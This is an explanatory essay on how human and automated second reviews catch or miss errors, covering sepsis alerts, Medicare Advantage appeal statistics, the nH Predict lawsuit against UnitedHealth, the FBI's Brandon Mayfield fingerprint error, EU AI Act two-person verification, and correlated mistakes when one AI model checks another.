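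A more basic gap in override data is that they omit cases where an alert should have fired but didn't, since staff had nothing to refuse. Wright and colleagues found that such failures are particularly difficult to detect. In its magazine, National Nurses United (2024) quotes Beebe as saying that she had sent patients to intensive care without any sepsis alert. It also cites an outside evaluation in which a widely used sepsis system missed more than 67% of cases. Epic, whose sepsis model many American hospitals adopted, told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found improved outcomes and that a newer version performs better.

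To find missed cases, hospitals can list everyone who turned out to have sepsis last year and check whether an alert fired, and whether it fired before staff began treatment. An alert that arrives two hours after the antibiotics would count as correct in most accuracy figures, even though it would not have helped anyone.

Alerts can also draw on nurses' worries. Researchers at Columbia University built a system called CONCERN, which estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write, including notes such as "seems off". Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a year-long trial with more than 60,000 patients. The system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods and reduced the risk of death by more than 35%. This is much stronger evidence than the surveys and anecdotes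 about other alerts, but it shows the value of the warning, not whether nurses were right to refuse it.

CONCERN depends on nurses checking patients and recording their observations as they see fit. If they changed their routines to avoid negative flags, as many nurses in the Black Book poll had, the system would have less reliable information about which patients worried them, and its warnings might come later.

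## Health insurance: appeals inside and outside the insurer

A nurse who rejects an alert can sometimes keep a treatment from starting. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care is in a weaker position, because she goes without it unless she appeals and wins. In Medicare Advantage, she usually has to appeal first to the insurer that refused.

Medicare is the US public insurance for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is the version that private companies run for the government. About half of all Medicare beneficiaries are in a Medicare Advantage plan. These plans require prior authorization for most expensive care, meaning they decide before the care begins whether to cover it.

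### One denial, from the plan to the judge

In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman is in the hospital with a broken hip. Her doctor wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Her insurer reviews the hospital's records and denies the request, saying she could recover at home.

She or her doctor can ask the plan to reconsider. A different person at the plan then reviews the case, and the doctor can add evidence, such as a therapist's note that she can't climb her own stairs. The health policy research group KFF explains in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) that if the plan upholds its denial, it must send the case to an outside reviewer even if she does nothing more. If she loses there too, and enough money is at stake, she can ask for a hearing before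 an administrative law judge.

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence | Does the plan pay for the nursing home meanwhile? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | The plan or a contractor | Hospital records and the doctor's request | No |
| Reconsideration | Someone else at the plan | The same file and anything the patient or doctor adds | No |
| Independent review | A contractor of the federal Medicare agency | The plan's file and further submissions | No, unless the reviewer reverses the denial |
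| Hearing | A judge in the federal health department, outside the Medicare agency | The full record and testimony | No, unless the judge reverses the denial |

In urgent cases, the plan and the independent reviewer each have 72 hours to decide, but a judge can take months. Healthcare Dive points out that patients who need this kind of care usually wait in hospital, which adds to their bills and ties up a bed. The woman could also pay for the nursing home herself and recover the money if she wins. If she can't afford that and goes home, a ruling in her favour months later would come too late to give her the therapy when she needed it.

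A patient already in the nursing home has a faster way to appeal. When the plan decides to stop paying, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before coverage ends, and can appeal directly to an outside Quality Improvement Organization. But payment still stops on the date in the notice. If she stays past it and loses the appeal, she must pay for the extra days, so even this appeal is risky for anyone without savings.

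### Of 100 denials, about nine reversed

In 2024 the plans decided 52.8 million requests and denied 7.7% of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). (An insurer that approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions has denied the request in part.) Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered. For every 100 denials, that gives

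100 × 0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3

Of every 100 denials, insurers reversed about nine, upheld about two, and received no appeal of the rest. The 11.5% of denials that were appealed is the patients' equivalent of the benefits office's override rate, and the 80.7% of appeals that succeeded is the share of refusals that take effect. One could accurately report either that four in five appeals succeed or that nine in ten denials stand.

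The appeal figures would imply that about 80% of all denials are mistaken only if the denials people appeal were like the ones they don't. If every appeal was decided correctly, at least nine of the 100 denials withheld care that the plan should have covered. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, the number would be about 98. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range.

Doctors have limited time and probably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would make the true error rate of denials much lower than 80%. But the patients least able to appeal may be the sickest ones, or those without a relative to make the calls, and their denials could be wrong just as often as anyone's. Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the problem. The health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report, using cases from June 2019, and found that 13% of the sampled prior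 authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is older and covers all kinds of care, so it may not apply to nursing homes today, but it suggests that the success rate of appeals greatly overstates the error rate of denials.

Insurers give another explanation for the reversals. AHIP, their trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials come from paperwork problems, such as doctors submitting incorrect information. KFF accepts that missing documents could explain some of them. If the hospital forgot to send the therapist's note about the stairs, the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file, and the second may have made a better one because the note had been added.

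A patient whose denial is reversed on appeal loses the same number of days whether the first reviewer misread the file or the file was missing documents. An insurer could find out how much the missing documents matter by taking a random sample of successful appeals and giving a new reviewer the original files, without the documents added later. If she still approves most of the requests, the first reviewers are misreading files. If she approves few, the insurer should call the hospital before it denies a request with an obvious gap.

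#### Why the 2025 figures look so different

KFF reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The figures for the year before were 7.7% and 80.7%, but most of the apparent worsening could come from a change in method.

The 2024 figures pool requests from all insurers. The 2025 figures cover only the six largest, which have 69% of members, and leave out urgent requests. They are also averages weighted by membership. Compared with pooling, this weighting gives more influence to insurers that receive few requests per member, which raises the average if those insurers deny a larger share. In 2024, for example, UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8%, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. For two such insurers with equal membership, the same decisions would give a denial rate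 of about 6.4% if requests were pooled and 8.5% if rates were averaged by membership.

The new rules require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so nobody can repeat the nine-in-100 calculation for 2025 from these disclosures alone.

### Is an insurer's own review worthless?

A patient who appeals a denial to the insurer is asking the company to spend money it has just decided not to spend. As at the benefits office and ICE, the second reviewer may share the first one's incentives, so one might expect the review to be worthless.

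In 2024, every large insurer reversed more than half of the denials it reconsidered, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the HHS inspector general, covers 19 insurers' decisions on admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

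UnitedHealth received 42% of these appeals and granted 99.7% of them. The overall rate was 95%, so the other insurers must have granted about 92% of theirs. UnitedHealth therefore can't be the main reason the overall rate was so high, although Healthcare Dive says that it largely drove the rate.

The insurer's own review is very useful to a patient who appeals, but it is less certain that the review is a good one. A reviewer who grants 997 of every 1,000 appeals either faces denials that are almost all wrong or isn't distinguishing between sound and unsound ones. Seeded cases could show which explanation is right. If the insurer mixed in 20 fictional appeals from patients who plainly didn't need a nursing home and the reviewers granted 19, the outcome would depend on whether somebody filed an appeal and hardly at all on what was in the file.

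A generous appeal process also doesn't give the insurer much reason to improve its first decisions. Of 100 denied admissions, patients would appeal 18 and win 17. The insurer would still not pay for the other 83 stays, although it might pay for alternatives such as a longer hospital stay or home nursing visits. UnitedHealth's denial rate for nursing homes was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Whatever it may have learned from its reversals evidently did not lower its denial rate. The inspector general recommended that the Medicare agency address whatever is going wrong in the initial reviews, and the agency neither agreed nor disagreed.

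HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the companion report on more intensive facilities, found that the same 19 insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Hospitals prepare the requests for all three kinds of facility, so careless paperwork alone probably doesn't explain why nursing-home appeals succeeded so much more often. The more intensive facilities cost more, which gives an insurer a stronger reason to uphold its denials. But doctors might also request them more often for patients who could manage with less intensive care, and the inspector general says the data can't show which denials were inappropriate.

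#### The effect of a reviewer outside the company

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. According to KFF, insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may examine their own denials more closely because they expect outside review.

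Differences in patients and services could also produce that gap, so it helps to compare the same company in two markets. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the marketplace, which fits the explanation. UnitedHealth fits less well, because it reversed 81% in Medicaid, where nobody automatically checks the denials it upholds. Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage despite the outside reviewer. The threat of independent review probably helps, but company policy seems to matter at least as much.

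A simple comparison of insurers' reversal rates with the independent reviewer's would mislead, because insurers determine which cases the reviewer receives. KFF's 80.7% also covers only the insurers' decisions. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 appeals, of which 800 deserve to succeed. If it grants 780 of those and rejects everything else, the independent reviewer receives 220 cases, 20 of them deserving, and reverses 9% if she decides them all correctly. If another insurer with the same appeals grants only 300 of the deserving ones, she receives 700 cases, 500 of them deserving, and reverses 71% with the same accuracy. A low reversal rate at the independent stage can therefore mean that the insurer has already granted the strong cases, perhaps because it knew she could review its decisions.

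Traditional Medicare, where the government pays for care directly, has a much lower reversal rate. In 2022, first-level appeals overturned 28.7% of appealed prior authorization denials. But the program requires authorization for only a few services, such as non-emergency ambulance rides, and appeals over medical equipment succeeded 63.9% of the time, far more often than the rest. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to whether removing the profit motive improves first decisions.

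### The dispute over nH Predict

The best-known conflict over software in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's parent group bought in 2020 and has since renamed Home & Community Care. NaviHealth also handles requests for other insurers. In June 2024 it processed half of the nursing-home requests that the inspector general examined. It denied 14% of those it processed, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

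These figures are about naviHealth as a contractor and don't show that nH Predict played any part in the denials. The data cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit against UnitedHealth is largely about patients whose coverage ended during a stay.

*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a commentary by an industry critic in HEALTH CARE un-covered, says that nH Predict compares each patient with a database of about six million others. It also describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Employees who missed the target allegedly risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought.

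If the target was real, its effect would depend on how managers applied it. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total. A 1% margin on the total is 10 days. If one patient develops an infection and needs 15 more days, the coordinator has to cut five days from the other 49 patients' stays to meet the target. If managers applied the margin to each patient separately, it would be about five hours. Either version would give the coordinator a personal reason to end a patient's coverage, unrelated to the patient's recovery. Fear of discipline can similarly keep nurses from overriding alerts.

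UnitedHealth rejects this account. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its Optum division denies that naviHealth is used to make adverse coverage decisions and says qualified physicians determine medical necessity under Medicare guidance. Optum describes nH Predict as a care-support tool that considers cognition, mobility and daily activities to help families and caregivers plan a recovery. UnitedHealthcare likewise told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only its medical directors make coverage decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

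Even if a physician signs every denial, the tool could still shape the result. If coordinators refer a patient to the medical director as the predicted date approaches, the prediction determines whose coverage comes into question and when. The physician is then a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but may provide little oversight. According to the senators' letter, the subcommittee's 2024 investigation drew on more than 280,000 pages of insurers' documents and found ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. This finding is stronger evidence than an allegation by plaintiffs, but it is tentative and comes from a Senate staff inquiry rather than a trial.

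The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The purchase brought new managers and procedures as well as closer ties to the software, so the increase can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. UnitedHealth says it had already been using nH Predict since July 2019.

#### Where the 90% error rate comes from

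Social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the number to the complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those who did won. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials would not be appealed, so their error rate would be unknown. The alleged figure therefore has the same selection problem as KFF's, in a much more extreme form.

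#### What the court has decided

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family says that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm ended his coverage, and that they then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that medical records show the fractures, that his side filed appeals, and that his later care was not covered, but it denies the plaintiffs' central allegations.

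The families filed the case in November 2023. UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss it, arguing in part that they had not completed every stage of appeal. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that Judge John Tunheim agreed that no plaintiff had done so, but excused them because they had suffered irreparable injury and further appeals would have been futile. According to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse the company of approving any appeal that reaches the late stages so that nobody completes the process. If they are right, those approvals also kept judges from reviewing the company's practices.

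Judge Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both are based on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, in which the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could win by showing that the company broke this promise, without proving that each denial was medically wrong.

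In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) also covers evaluations, pay and discipline for post-acute care coordinators since November 2017, which should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code. Elkins did not decide whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which she called a question for later in the case.

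The latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, was procedural. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains that UnitedHealth wanted to add the filed-rate defence. This doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year late. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed the amendment and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet represent other patients, and neither side has won on the main question.

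### New denials after a successful appeal

A patient who wins an appeal may still not get the full course of care. Each notice ending coverage concerns whether she still needs the nursing home after a certain date. If she wins, the plan can decide soon afterward that she has recovered enough and send another notice. This is sometimes reasonable, since people do recover, but a plan could also keep sending notices until the patient gives up.

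Families describe something similar. Skilled Nursing News reports the case of an 82-year-old man with a fractured back. His son, Robby Martin, says UnitedHealth cut his father's rehabilitation coverage several times and that the appeals exhausted his father, who went home and died from a fall. UnitedHealth disputes the lawsuit's allegations, and one family's account can't establish how often this happens or whether the later cuts were unjustified.

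Accounts of patients receiving new denials within days of winning an appeal are plausible, but the public evidence is mostly individual stories. The senators have asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients won an appeal against a notice and then received another one, and the average time between the two. They wrote that gaps in the reporting rules let insurers hide the full extent of their denials.

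An ordinary reversal rate would hide the problem. If a patient has an 80% chance of winning each appeal and must win four in a row to finish her treatment, her chance of finishing is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. (This assumes the appeals are independent, which they probably aren't, since a strong case tends to remain strong.) The insurer could still truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed. Regulators would need to track patients as well as appeals, for instance by publishing what share of the patients who won an appeal were still receiving covered care two weeks later, and the reasons for any new notice.

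### Laws on who must review a denial

Under federal rules for Medicare Advantage, a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review a request before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary. On reconsideration, someone who took no part in the first decision must decide, and if the dispute is about medical necessity, that person must be a physician with appropriate expertise. The physician can still work for the same company, but the automatic referral to an outside reviewer then adds someone whose employer doesn't pay for the care.

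California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Both laws govern the qualifications and conduct of the person who issues the denial, and neither requires a different reviewer on appeal.

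The two state laws would also do little for the woman with the broken hip, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth for that reason. The state laws matter mainly for people with other insurance that states regulate.

Arizona's wording is the stricter of the two, because a qualified doctor can approve a recommendation without reading the file. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that the insurer Cigna used a system, PxDx, that let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, every denial had a physician's name on it. To enforce a rule about individual review, a regulator would have to check what the doctor opened and for how long, and insurers' software probably records both already.

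## The Mayfield fingerprint error: when a second reviewer repeats the first

A reviewer outside the insurance company has no money at stake in a denial, which removes one reason to repeat the first decision, but other reasons can remain. In 2004, three FBI Laboratory examiners and a court-appointed outside expert all matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to the wrong man. A computer search had proposed him as one of several candidates, and each of the four could have refused the match.

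The Office of the Inspector General, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, reconstructed what happened in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

### From a list of 20 candidates to an arrest

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI, through Interpol, to help identify them. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked the features of one print, and a computer compared them with the prints of more than 47 million people. It returned up to 20 candidates from each database, ranked by similarity. Green compared the candidates' prints with the Madrid print and settled on the man ranked fourth on one of the lists. He was Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because of a teenage arrest that led to no conviction.

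FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, gave the job to John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, who knew that a colleague, Green, had already declared a match. Massey confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners also agreed, without doing a complete examination of his own. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger, and Wieners later said this had given him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation that a separate touch had left that part.

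Two other colleagues looked at the prints informally, and both noticed differences. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in his available time. The other did not believe there had been a separate touch, but he also ran short of time. He gave the prints back to Green and may have mentioned his concerns in passing. Neither was an official reviewer, so nobody had to record or answer their doubts.

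FBI agents put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and secretly searched his home and office. They found no record of recent foreign travel and nothing else linking him to the bombings. They learned that he was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute.

On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison of the prints was negative. Green and Wieners re-examined the prints and stood by the match. On 21 April Wieners explained the match to about ten Spanish officials in Madrid, at least one of whom disagreed emphatically. Wieners left expecting the Spanish to come to agree, but the FBI's attaché in Madrid, who had translated at the meeting, was unsure what they would conclude. Two of the Spanish officials later told the inspector general that nobody on their side had expressed agreement, and that they had only promised to look again.

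In early May, reporters began asking about an American suspect, and the FBI feared that Mayfield would flee. Agents arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony is important to a case and who might not obey a subpoena. On 19 May, the court's expert agreed with the FBI's match. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

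### What each check could have caught

| Check | What the reviewer worked from | Could it have caught the error? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massey's verification | The same prints, knowing Green's conclusion | Yes, because the upper left part did not match |
| "Peer review" of Green's report | The written report | No, it covered only format and required contents |
| FBI field investigation | Travel records, searches and surveillance | It could raise doubts but not clear Mayfield |
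| Spanish police | The same prints, with their own examiners | Yes, and it did, but they could not stop the arrest |
| Judge who issued the warrant | The FBI's affidavit | Perhaps, with a full account of the Spanish objection |
| Court's expert | The same prints, knowing the FBI's conclusion | Yes, but he agreed with the FBI |

The Spanish objection had no effect for 36 days, until the Spanish police could name somebody else. That is a very high bar for a refusal, because a reviewer can have good grounds for thinking that a print is not Mayfield's without knowing whose it is. The inspector general concluded that the FBI should have found out exactly why the Spanish disagreed and then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to a view. The FBI did neither before repeating that it was certain.

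The field investigation had the most independent evidence, since a passport record can't share an error with a fingerprint comparison. But the laboratory had called the match a "100% identification", and somebody who treats a match as certain can't let any other evidence count against it. Instead of doubting the match, the agents changed their theory of the crime. They speculated that Mayfield might have touched the bag in the United States before somebody else took it to Spain, or might have travelled under a false name.

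If the laboratory had stated its uncertainty honestly, the agents' findings would have carried some weight. Suppose it had put the odds that the print was Mayfield's at 1,000 to 1 in favor, and the agents had judged their failure to find any link 50 times as likely if he was innocent as if he was guilty. The odds would then have fallen to 20 to 1. That might still justify watching him, but it is a much weaker basis for jailing him.

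The judge received a softened account of the dispute and so couldn't give the Spanish objection proper weight. An early draft of the affidavit described the negative Spanish report, but the final version did not mention it specifically. It acknowledged that the preliminary Spanish findings were inconsistent with the FBI's, then added that the Spanish were believed to have "felt satisfied" after the meeting in Madrid.

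Massey's knowledge of Green's verdict may not explain the whole error. Some members of an international panel that the FBI convened called his verification "tainted". The inspector general did not find compelling evidence for this, partly because Massey declined an interview and had not been required to write down his reasoning. The court's expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, but he had no colleague to please. *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a set of slides by the FBI examiner Gische, describes him as the defence's expert. If so, he had good reason to look for a mistake, but he still made the same one.

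The resemblance between the prints was probably the larger problem. Ten features of the Madrid print matched both Daoud's finger and Mayfield's, which the inspector general considered extremely unusual. Once the examiners had noticed this resemblance, what they had seen in Mayfield's clear print led them to find further features in the blurred Madrid print that were not there.

The computer search made such a coincidence more likely. If a resemblance this close occurs by chance in one person in ten million, a search of 47 million people will find about five such people. Daoud was not in the database, so every candidate on the list was wrong, and the program had selected them because their prints closely resembled his. An examiner may therefore do worse on candidates from such a search than her record on ordinary comparisons suggests.

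### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses an error with probability e. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability e². If their mistakes have correlation r, the probability is

e² + r·e(1 − e)

To see why, we can score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of their scores. That average equals the product of the two average scores, e², plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations, each √(e(1 − e)), which gives r·e(1 − e).

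With e = 0.10, a reviewer working alone misses one error in ten. Dividing the formula by e gives the chance that the second reviewer also misses an error the first one missed. The last column follows from that chance.

| Correlation r | Both miss the error | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

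If the correlation is 0.5, a manager who multiplies 10% by 10% and expects one error in a hundred to get through will underestimate the rate by a factor of more than five.

Reviewers don't have to influence each other for their errors to be correlated. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older result by Eckhardt and Lee about software, which is that separately developed programs fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The same reasoning works for people. Suppose 10% of wrong matches are hard to recognise and 90% are easy, and each reviewer misses 55% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if they work in separate rooms and never learn each other's answers, both miss

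0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%

of the wrong matches, over three times the 1% that independence would give. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind reduces the figure to about 1.7%, when independence would give 0.1%. Mayfield's print was one of the hard cases, so a third or fourth examiner with the same two images might well have made the same mistake.

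### What the FBI changed

In 2004, FBI examiners could choose their own verifier and consult him. If he declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask another examiner, and nobody had to record the first refusal. ICE supervisors also overruled officers' refusals, but their records at least preserved the officer's objection. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), describes a laboratory culture in which disagreement was "not an expected response".

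By 2011 a supervisor chose the verifier, who had to record an examination on unmarked photographs. Examiners also had to document what they saw in a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's prints, which made it harder to find new features by working backward from the suspect's finger. An examiner who wanted to explain away a difference, as Green did with the separate touch, needed physical evidence such as misaligned ridges.

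The FBI called the ordinary verifier's examination "independent" in its procedures, even though the verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion. A verifier who knows that conclusion can still find a mistake, but is less likely to than one who examines the prints without knowing it.

For the riskiest cases, the FBI added blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. It applies when a case produces a conclusion about only one print, as Mayfield's did. If that conclusion is a match, it receives both an ordinary verification and a blind one. The blind examiner comes from a different team and gets plain photographs, because images from the search program would suggest that a computer had proposed a match.

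A blind check fails if the reviewer can guess the first examiner's conclusion. If the FBI sent only matches for blind verification, every examiner would soon expect a match, so it also sends single prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive. The examiners the inspector general interviewed said they couldn't guess the first conclusion from the package they received.

The FBI had also considered adding decoy prints to the packages, but Wieners reported that realistic ones were difficult and slow to prepare. Like the seeded cases in the benefits office, the decoys would have shown how often examiners catch a false match. The system the FBI chose hides the first verdict but does not measure that rate.

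The FBI also handles disagreements differently now. If another laboratory objects, the FBI must document the nature and extent of the conflict and have its own later conclusion blind verified. When two FBI examiners disagree, they first exchange notes and discuss the print, and an unresolved dispute can go up through several levels of management. The inspector general had recommended using fresh examiners instead, because one examiner might talk the other into agreeing. The FBI kept the discussions, but any match that results must now be blind verified, and the case file must record that the dispute took place. This is a reasonable compromise, since discussion can correct a careless objection and the blind check gives some protection against a persuasive colleague.

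### Evidence on blind verification

The best evidence for blind checking in these reviews is the Black Box study, an FBI study of examiners' accuracy. The inspector general reports that examiners were right in 99.8% of their identifications and 85% of their exclusions. Other participants who examined the same prints without knowing the first answer caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions.

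That is encouraging, but false matches were rare in the study, so "every" may refer to only a few errors. The study also tested individual decisions rather than a laboratory's whole process. The FBI chose the prints to resemble the results of a search through the prints of more than 58 million people, which makes the test more relevant to Mayfield's case. But the study can't show whether a blind examiner would have caught a coincidence as unusual as his.

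The study did not measure the harm of knowing the earlier verdict, because it had no comparison group that knew it. The mammography experiment described earlier, in which wrong AI suggestions misled radiologists, comes closer to measuring this. A fingerprint examiner who sees a respected colleague's conclusion may be under similar pressure, although a person's verdict may not have the same effect as a computer's suggestion.

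The FBI's procedure could provide a better test. Each single match goes to one examiner who knows the verdict and another who does not, so the laboratory could compare how often the two refuse. If blind examiners refused 3% of matches and informed ones 1%, knowing the verdict would probably be suppressing objections. The laboratory would need to assign examiners to the two roles at random, and someone would still have to check whether the additional objections were correct.

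The evidence that examiners became more willing to object is weaker. Disagreements were extremely unusual at the time of the Mayfield error, but every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few, and they said they felt free to disagree. The FBI said then that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since 2004. This is only partly reassuring, because an error that all the reviewers agree on is likely to remain unknown. The Mayfield error was discovered because another police force kept working on the print.

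### Two people under Article 14(5)

From December 2027, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will bar organisations from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition in camera footage, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so the people most exposed to a wrongful arrest may not get the second check.

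Article 14(5) does not define "separately". Under Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, both people can work for the same organisation and one of them can be the system's operator. The recital also suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient.

"Separately" is better interpreted as requiring each person to reach and record a conclusion before learning the other's. The operator could still be one of the two, as long as the second person can't see what the operator decided. If "separately" only required each person to confirm the match in his own name, it would add almost nothing to "at least two". Green and Massey would have met that requirement, since both were highly trained and each confirmed the identification.

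Even then, both people would know that the system had proposed a match. An organisation could reduce this influence by showing them several similar faces, without scores or rankings, and asking whether any of them is the person in the footage. Some sets should contain no match, or the reviewers will learn to pick the closest candidate, which was a mistake in Mayfield's case.

A log of only the two reviewers' names and the times of their reviews would not be enough to check any of this. It should also record what was on each reviewer's screen, including any earlier verdict, and the answer each gave before they talked.

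The rule should also count everyone the organisation asks. If one of the two people refuses, the organisation might find a third and claim that two people have confirmed the match. Suppose each person wrongly confirms a false match 10% of the time, with unrelated errors. Two people will both confirm it 1% of the time, but at least two out of three will confirm it 2.8% of the time. Asking a third person can be sensible when the first two disagree, but the refusal should stay in the file and the third person should not know about it. An organisation that wants the full protection of two confirmations would treat a single refusal as final unless new evidence appears.

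### AI as the second reviewer

An organisation that can't afford two human reviewers might ask a second AI system to check the first. The cheapest way is to run the same model again with a different prompt. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) offers a good test of how much this adds. Eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Each set-up agreed with labels already assigned by human coders on roughly 70% of the questions.

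On 191 of 1,199 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, which differed from the human label. If each had erred independently on 30% of questions, the chance of all eight erring on a given question would be 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%. The expected number of such questions in the whole set would then be 0.08, even counting those where the eight chose different wrong labels.

An office might use one main set-up and have the other seven check its answers. The main set-up disagreed with the human coders on about 365 questions, and on 191 of those (52%) the other seven all gave the same answer as the main set-up. Accuracy was higher when all eight agreed, at 79.0% compared with 69.6% for the main set-up on all questions, but the unanimous answer was still wrong about one time in five.

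Some of those 191 answers may be defensible, since the coders' labels are imperfect and a question about hospital funding could reasonably go under health or public spending. This weakens the estimate of how often the model was wrong, but it gives no reason to treat the eight answers as eight independent opinions. Repeating the same run adds even less, since only 5.42% of questions ever received a different label when Yorke ran the main set-up five times without changing it.

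Using a model from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 computer programs written by nine models. At least 62% had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem also reports that Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more correlated as the models became more capable. If that continues, a better second model will miss fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those it misses will be ones the first model also missed.

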